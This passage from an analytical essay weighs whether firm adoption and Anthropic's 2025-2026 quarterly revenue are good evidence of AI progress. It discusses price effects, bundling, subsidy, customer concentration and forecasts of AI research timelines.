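The flat share is limited evidence against AI's usefulness because it doesn't measure the size of each firm's gain. A firm that gained 0.1% from AI last year and 5% this year counts once in both years. Competition can also pass the benefit to customers. If every insurer halves the cost of handling claims and cuts its premiums to match, no insurer's profit rises. On the other hand, executives may credit AI with gains that came from elsewhere, as METR's developers did when they believed that AI had saved them time. The flat share therefore can't settle whether the benefit grew. It does show that many firms expanded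 their use of agents before they could point to a profit, so expansion alone is poor evidence that the agents work.

### How adoption can outrun capability

Firms may adopt AI because their competitors have, or because a chief executive has promised investors an AI strategy. Bundling can also raise usage figures. When a software company adds an assistant to an office suite that its customers already pay for, millions of people may try it at least once, and the count of active users will rise even if nobody would have bought the assistant separately.

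Price changes can distort both usage and revenue as measures of progress. If a company cuts the price of a task by 40% and customers run 50% more tasks in response, usage rises by 50% and revenue falls by 10%, though the model is the same. A forecaster could see either progress or decline, depending on which measure they followed. The Irish Times reports a price difference of this size, with one of Anthropic's newest models completing tasks 40% more cheaply than its predecessor.

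Investors may also be paying part of the customer's bill. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were 201% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express. Those expenses included model development, so they do not prove that the company sold its service below cost. A year later, they were 55% of revenue. *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (Kahawatungu, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. Subsidy is therefore a less plausible explanation for Anthropic's recent revenue than for its revenue in 2025.

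Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival AI developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers. Any such developers presumably thought Claude was good, but they were paying for material to copy, not for help with everyday work such as an accountant's tax returns.

### What Anthropic's growth shows

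Anthropic's quarterly revenue is the most detailed public record of how quickly demand for a leading AI model can change. The first two rows are differences between totals reported in press accounts of the prospectus.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | about $2.1 billion | |
| January to March 2026 | about $4.7 billion | about 130% |
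| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | about 145% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | 45% |

The surge followed the sharp improvement in coding agents that users reported in November 2025. Anthropic had sold its coding agent, Claude Code, since 2025, so the product's existence can't explain the timing. The new models are a likelier explanation. The change showed up far more strongly in revenue than in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark, so revenue was the better guide to practical progress in this case.

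However, Anthropic also kept improving Claude Code, and it cut the price of the model it launched in November 2025. No customer had the old model in the new product at the new price, so the revenue figures cannot separate the effects of the model, the product and the price. They do show that the combination had become much more useful.

Revenue figures are also weak evidence of how general the models are. The Irish Times describes Claude Code as the product that met a definite need and says that Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for a much bigger market beyond coding. Financial Express reports that customers also use Claude for research, analysis and other complex work, and that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, each spend at least $100,000 a year on it. Nearly every large company employs programmers, so spending by many companies is not strong evidence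 of use across many kinds of work. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. A breakdown of revenue by type of work would be more informative than the total. If legal, scientific and administrative work each grew to the size that coding has now, with little special engineering for each, the case that the models are general would be much stronger.

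The third-quarter slowdown shows another limit of revenue as a measure. Mowshowitz blames it on rivals' models, problems with Anthropic's retention of customer data from its Fable models, and users' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus. He also mentions claims that usage falls in summer. None of these explanations implies that Anthropic's models had stopped improving, and Claude Opus 5, which some users disliked, set a record on ARC-AGI-3 that July. A company's revenue depends on how its models compare with its competitors', so its growth can slow even while every model on the market improves. Total spending on all AI models would avoid this problem, but a reliable total would require better figures from OpenAI.

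By November 2026, revenue and research evidence supported different forecasts. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. Largely because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. None of the simple models they list uses revenue, which the group had adopted as an anchor less than three months earlier. Anthropic's sales that autumn, taken alone, would probably have led a forecaster to move the date later.
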